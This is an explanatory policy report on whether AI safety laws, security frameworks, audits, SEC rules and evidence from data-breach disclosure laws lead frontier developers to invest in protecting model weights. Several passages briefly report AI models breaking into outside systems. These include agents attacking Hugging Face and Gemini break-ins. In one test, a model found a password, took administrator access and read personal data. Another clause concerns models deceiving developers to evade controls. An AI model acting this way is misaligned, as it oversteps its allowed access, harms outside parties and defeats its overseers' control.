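The state fines are too small to alter a large developer's budget. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about $3 million every 48 minutes. The EU's 3% limit is more serious, as it would have been about $138 million on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion.

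### Published frameworks and outside audits

Publishing a security framework could affect investment sooner than reporting incidents, because a company has to describe its protections before anyone attempts a theft. SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year and publish changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The law also prohibits them from lying about whether they follow their frameworks.

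A developer still decides what to promise in its framework. It can remove a control it finds too expensive, as long as it publishes the new version. Anthropic narrowed its insider requirement openly in May 2025, so a duty to publish would not have prevented the change. A developer may also write vague promises to avoid breaking them.

Illinois requires the most checking. From 2028, large developers must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check whether they follow their frameworks, and must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the final New York law dropped a similar requirement.

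An audit could reveal unfinished work, such as the exceptions and bypasses that Anthropic admitted when it activated ASL-3. But the auditor checks the company against the company's own framework, much as the certifiers of Responsible Care could check chemical companies only against that programme's standards. A developer whose framework promises only modest security could pass and still be vulnerable to theft by a state.

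The EU code requires security measures as well as disclosure. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including disloyal insiders and outsiders without a state's resources, and put suitable protection in place. If developers spend more on security after signing, it may be because of this requirement rather than the duty to report.

The American government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord could bring in outside auditors before the Illinois law does, but no court can enforce it, and a company can set up a board committee without spending much on security.

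### The 2023 OpenAI intrusion under these rules

An intruder breached OpenAI in 2023, and the company kept the incident from the public and the FBI. Disclosure rules are meant to prevent such secrecy, but for the most part they would not have done so in this case.

None of the three state laws would have required OpenAI to report the break-in, because the intruder took messages about its technology but did not reach the weights or injure anyone. The earlier version of the New York law, which also listed critical failures of a developer's controls, probably would not have applied either. OpenAI could have argued that a break-in to a messaging system did not suggest that a model would cause critical harm.

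The EU code is harder to apply. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and the stolen messages reportedly included details of GPT-4, but OpenAI could have argued that a discussion of a model is different from the model itself. Even if the AI Office had disagreed, it would have received the report in confidence, so OpenAI's customers and rivals might still have learned nothing until the New York Times article.

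A published framework would not have exposed the weakness. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and OpenAI could have done so truthfully while any employee's login still gave access to the forum. That requirement also does not cover most of the intrusions of autumn 2026, in which outsiders reached code and staff messages.

The state laws may also not cover break-ins by the models themselves. If OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face, the attack did not meet California's definition of a loss of control. OpenAI might still have had to report it under the clause on models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. However, that clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception and requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk.

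### Evidence from data breach laws

The AI laws are too new to evaluate. The closest precedent is California's 2002 law that made companies tell customers when someone had gained unauthorised access to their personal data. Every other state later passed a similar law, but in different years, so researchers can compare companies that already had to disclose breaches with companies that did not.

Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment*, directly measured one part of security, the age of the web server software at 213,810 companies. When a browser requests a web page, the server usually replies with the name and version of its software, and Murciano-Goroff used copies of these replies saved by the Internet Archive. Old versions often have known flaws, and he found that companies running them were more likely to suffer a breach. Updates are usually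 free, but staff have to test them and sometimes rewrite parts of the website.

He then compared companies based in California with those elsewhere, before and after the law. The law led Californian companies to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer. His introduction gives an estimate of 1.7%, or a third of a month (about ten days), which implies that the software would otherwise have been about 19 months old. Companies with the 1,000 most popular websites moved to software about a month newer.

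Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The estimate may be too low because companies in other states also had to obey the law if they had Californian customers. Companies might also have responded with security work that server updates do not show.

Disclosure laws appear to have had a stronger effect on encryption where they gave companies a reason to use it. Many states excuse a company from notifying customers if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker (2011) found more investment in encryption in states with this exemption. Companies may therefore invest in whatever removes the duty to disclose, even when it does not keep intruders out. Encryption makes stolen data less useful, but intruders can still break in.

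*Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* also found that companies became more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after states passed breach disclosure laws. *Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found increases at companies in states with stricter laws and at those with a higher risk of a breach. Other companies did not increase their investment, and their risk of a breach rose. Insiders also made larger profits from selling shares after the laws passed, particularly at companies that had not increased investment.

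Researchers disagree about whether the extra work prevented breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found a significant fall in their number. It also found that companies covered by the laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in information technology and to fix weaknesses in their controls. Breach counts are hard to interpret because disclosure laws also reveal breaches that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and this more complete reporting could offset a real improvement in security in the data.

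Identity theft is less affected by this problem, because victims can report it even if the company says nothing. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). But this could have happened without any new security investment, because customers who hear about a breach can watch their bank accounts or cancel their cards. People outside an AI developer have no similar way to make stolen weights harmless.

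The threat of losing customers may also be weaker than legislators expected. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, found no fall in revenue at an American retailer after it disclosed a breach. The study covers only one retailer, and businesses that buy AI models may be more careful than shoppers. Still, if customers stay, a company has less reason to spend money preventing breaches it would have to disclose.

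### Research spending after a disclosure

A company that has to disclose a breach might pay for better security by cutting other work. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025) examined 928 mandatory disclosures at 355 listed American companies between 2004 and 2024. They compared research and development spending as a share of sales before a disclosure and up to five years after it.

The ratio fell by 0.03, or three cents per dollar of sales, which is a large cut against an average of 11 cents. The fall was greater at high-technology companies and those that spent heavily on marketing, and smaller at service companies and those with a high market value relative to sales. Frontier developers have traits from both groups, so it is unclear from the study what they would do.

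Singh and colleagues suggest that companies moved money towards security and repairing their reputations, but the study did not measure either kind of spending. Companies might instead have cut research because the breaches were expensive. All the disclosures were mandatory, so the study also cannot separate the effect of disclosing a breach from the effect of having one. Kamiya and colleagues found no such cut in research among the victims they studied.

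The detailed estimates need particular caution, because the direction of the result is more believable than its size. If the full model uses the companies' characteristics in their original units, it implies that research spending at an average company would fall by about 24 cents per dollar of sales, which is more than twice what the average company spent.

### Whether reporting rewards companies for not looking

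Because a company can report only the intrusions it knows about, a rule requiring it to disclose every one it finds may lead it to search less carefully. Anthropic's search of its own records led to weeks of bad publicity, which Google avoided until September 2026 by staying silent.

Suppose a search costs $1 million, and there is a 10% chance that an intruder is in the company's systems. If the search finds the intruder, the company avoids a $30 million loss. Publicity costs the company $25 million, and a confidential report costs $5 million in staff time and official scrutiny.

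| Reporting rule | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of not searching |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $1 million | $3 million |
| Public report required | $3.5 million | $3 million |
| Public report required, and a 40% chance that someone else exposes an intrusion | $3.5 million | $4 million |
| Confidential report required | $1.5 million | $3 million |

In this invented example, a company that must report intrusions publicly does slightly better by not searching for them. Searching becomes the better choice again if the chance that someone else will expose the intrusion is above 20%. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents, so a developer whose models attack other companies should expect to be discovered. Outsiders are less likely to expose a theft of weights, because the thief has a strong reason to keep quiet.

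Confidential reports reduce the temptation, which is a good argument for the way the state laws handle them. But confidentiality also spares the company the public attention that went with more security hiring in Bana and colleagues' study, so legislators have to weigh one benefit against the other.

Some evidence suggests that companies under-report. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni analysed 445 notices that companies issued in 2014, raised the question of missing reports, and proposed stricter rules on the notices' content to stop companies from playing down the danger to customers. Some state laws also let a company decide whether a breach is likely to cause harm before it has to notify anyone. Kesari (2024) uses this difference, among others, to classify the laws. The AI laws' injury requirement may similarly let developers conclude that they have nothing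 to report.

According to Murciano-Goroff, the Kansas City Fed study found that laws capping the civil penalty for a breach were more effective at reducing identity theft. He suggests that the cap makes companies more willing to tell customers about a breach promptly, but that it could also weaken their incentive to prevent breaches.

The better reply to the objection is to require companies to look for incidents. *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, an essay in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that disclosure rules should be part of a broader set of cybersecurity regulations. For AI developers, those regulations could include minimum standards for keeping and searching logs, with an auditor to check that staff do so. Illinois's audits could provide this check if a developer's framework includes such searches. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's reporting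 deadline also starts to run once a company has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by refusing to confirm what its staff already suspect.

### Disclosure to investors

Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Their annual reports must also explain how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. Unlike the reports under the state laws, these disclosures are public.

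This rule is more likely than SB 53 to make a theft of weights public, since investors would care about the loss of a company's most valuable asset whether or not anyone was injured. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. The rule applies to Google and Meta. It has also applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). It would not have applied to OpenAI in 2023, because OpenAI had no listed shares then. Even a listed company might have decided that a theft of only staff messages was not important to investors.

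The SEC rule also concerns attacks on a company's own systems and information. Gemini's break-ins harmed other companies' systems, so Google could have a good argument that it did not have to report them.

A company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and it can be sued if the document is misleading. Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on 26 October 2026, is therefore better evidence than a blog post. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to strengthen protection against the theft of weights and other intellectual property. It warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su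 IA* (2026) adds that the company might pause again if new abilities made its security inadequate.

This is one of the few known cases in which a developer held back a frontier model specifically to prevent theft. OpenAI's pauses in the summer were also meant to correct its models' behaviour. The prospectus shows that disclosure rules can reveal an investment, but not that they caused it. Anthropic may have wanted stronger security before investors examined the company, or it may have made the same decision because its next model was more dangerous.

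The prospectus also said that four models had entered outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. These are probably the four incidents that Anthropic had already announced, although Hindustan Times called them previously undisclosed. The prospectus added new details, including that one model found a password, gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information.

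About 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing deal with risks. These include theft by states, employees and people hired under false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and bring new regulation, Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. Nuclear operators faced the same risk from accidents at one another's plants.

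Prospectuses normally include long lists of risks, which help protect a company from lawsuits but do not prove that it has spent money on the problems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he is right, a document written for investors may understate security investment because investors see it as a cost.

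On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on security, monitoring and model behaviour. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security issues.

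The announcement may describe the delay mentioned in the prospectus or a longer version of it. Either way, Anthropic accepted the delay while its new shareholders were watching, which is evidence that a stock-market listing does not always make a developer put speed first. Amodei also used the announcement to call for laws imposing similar checks on every frontier developer, so the company had a political reason to publicise the delay.

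Neither disclosure has revealed a security budget. Press accounts of the prospectus say Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but give no separate amount for security. The SEC does not require companies to report that amount, so investors can learn that a company delayed a model to protect its weights but not how much it spent on protecting them.
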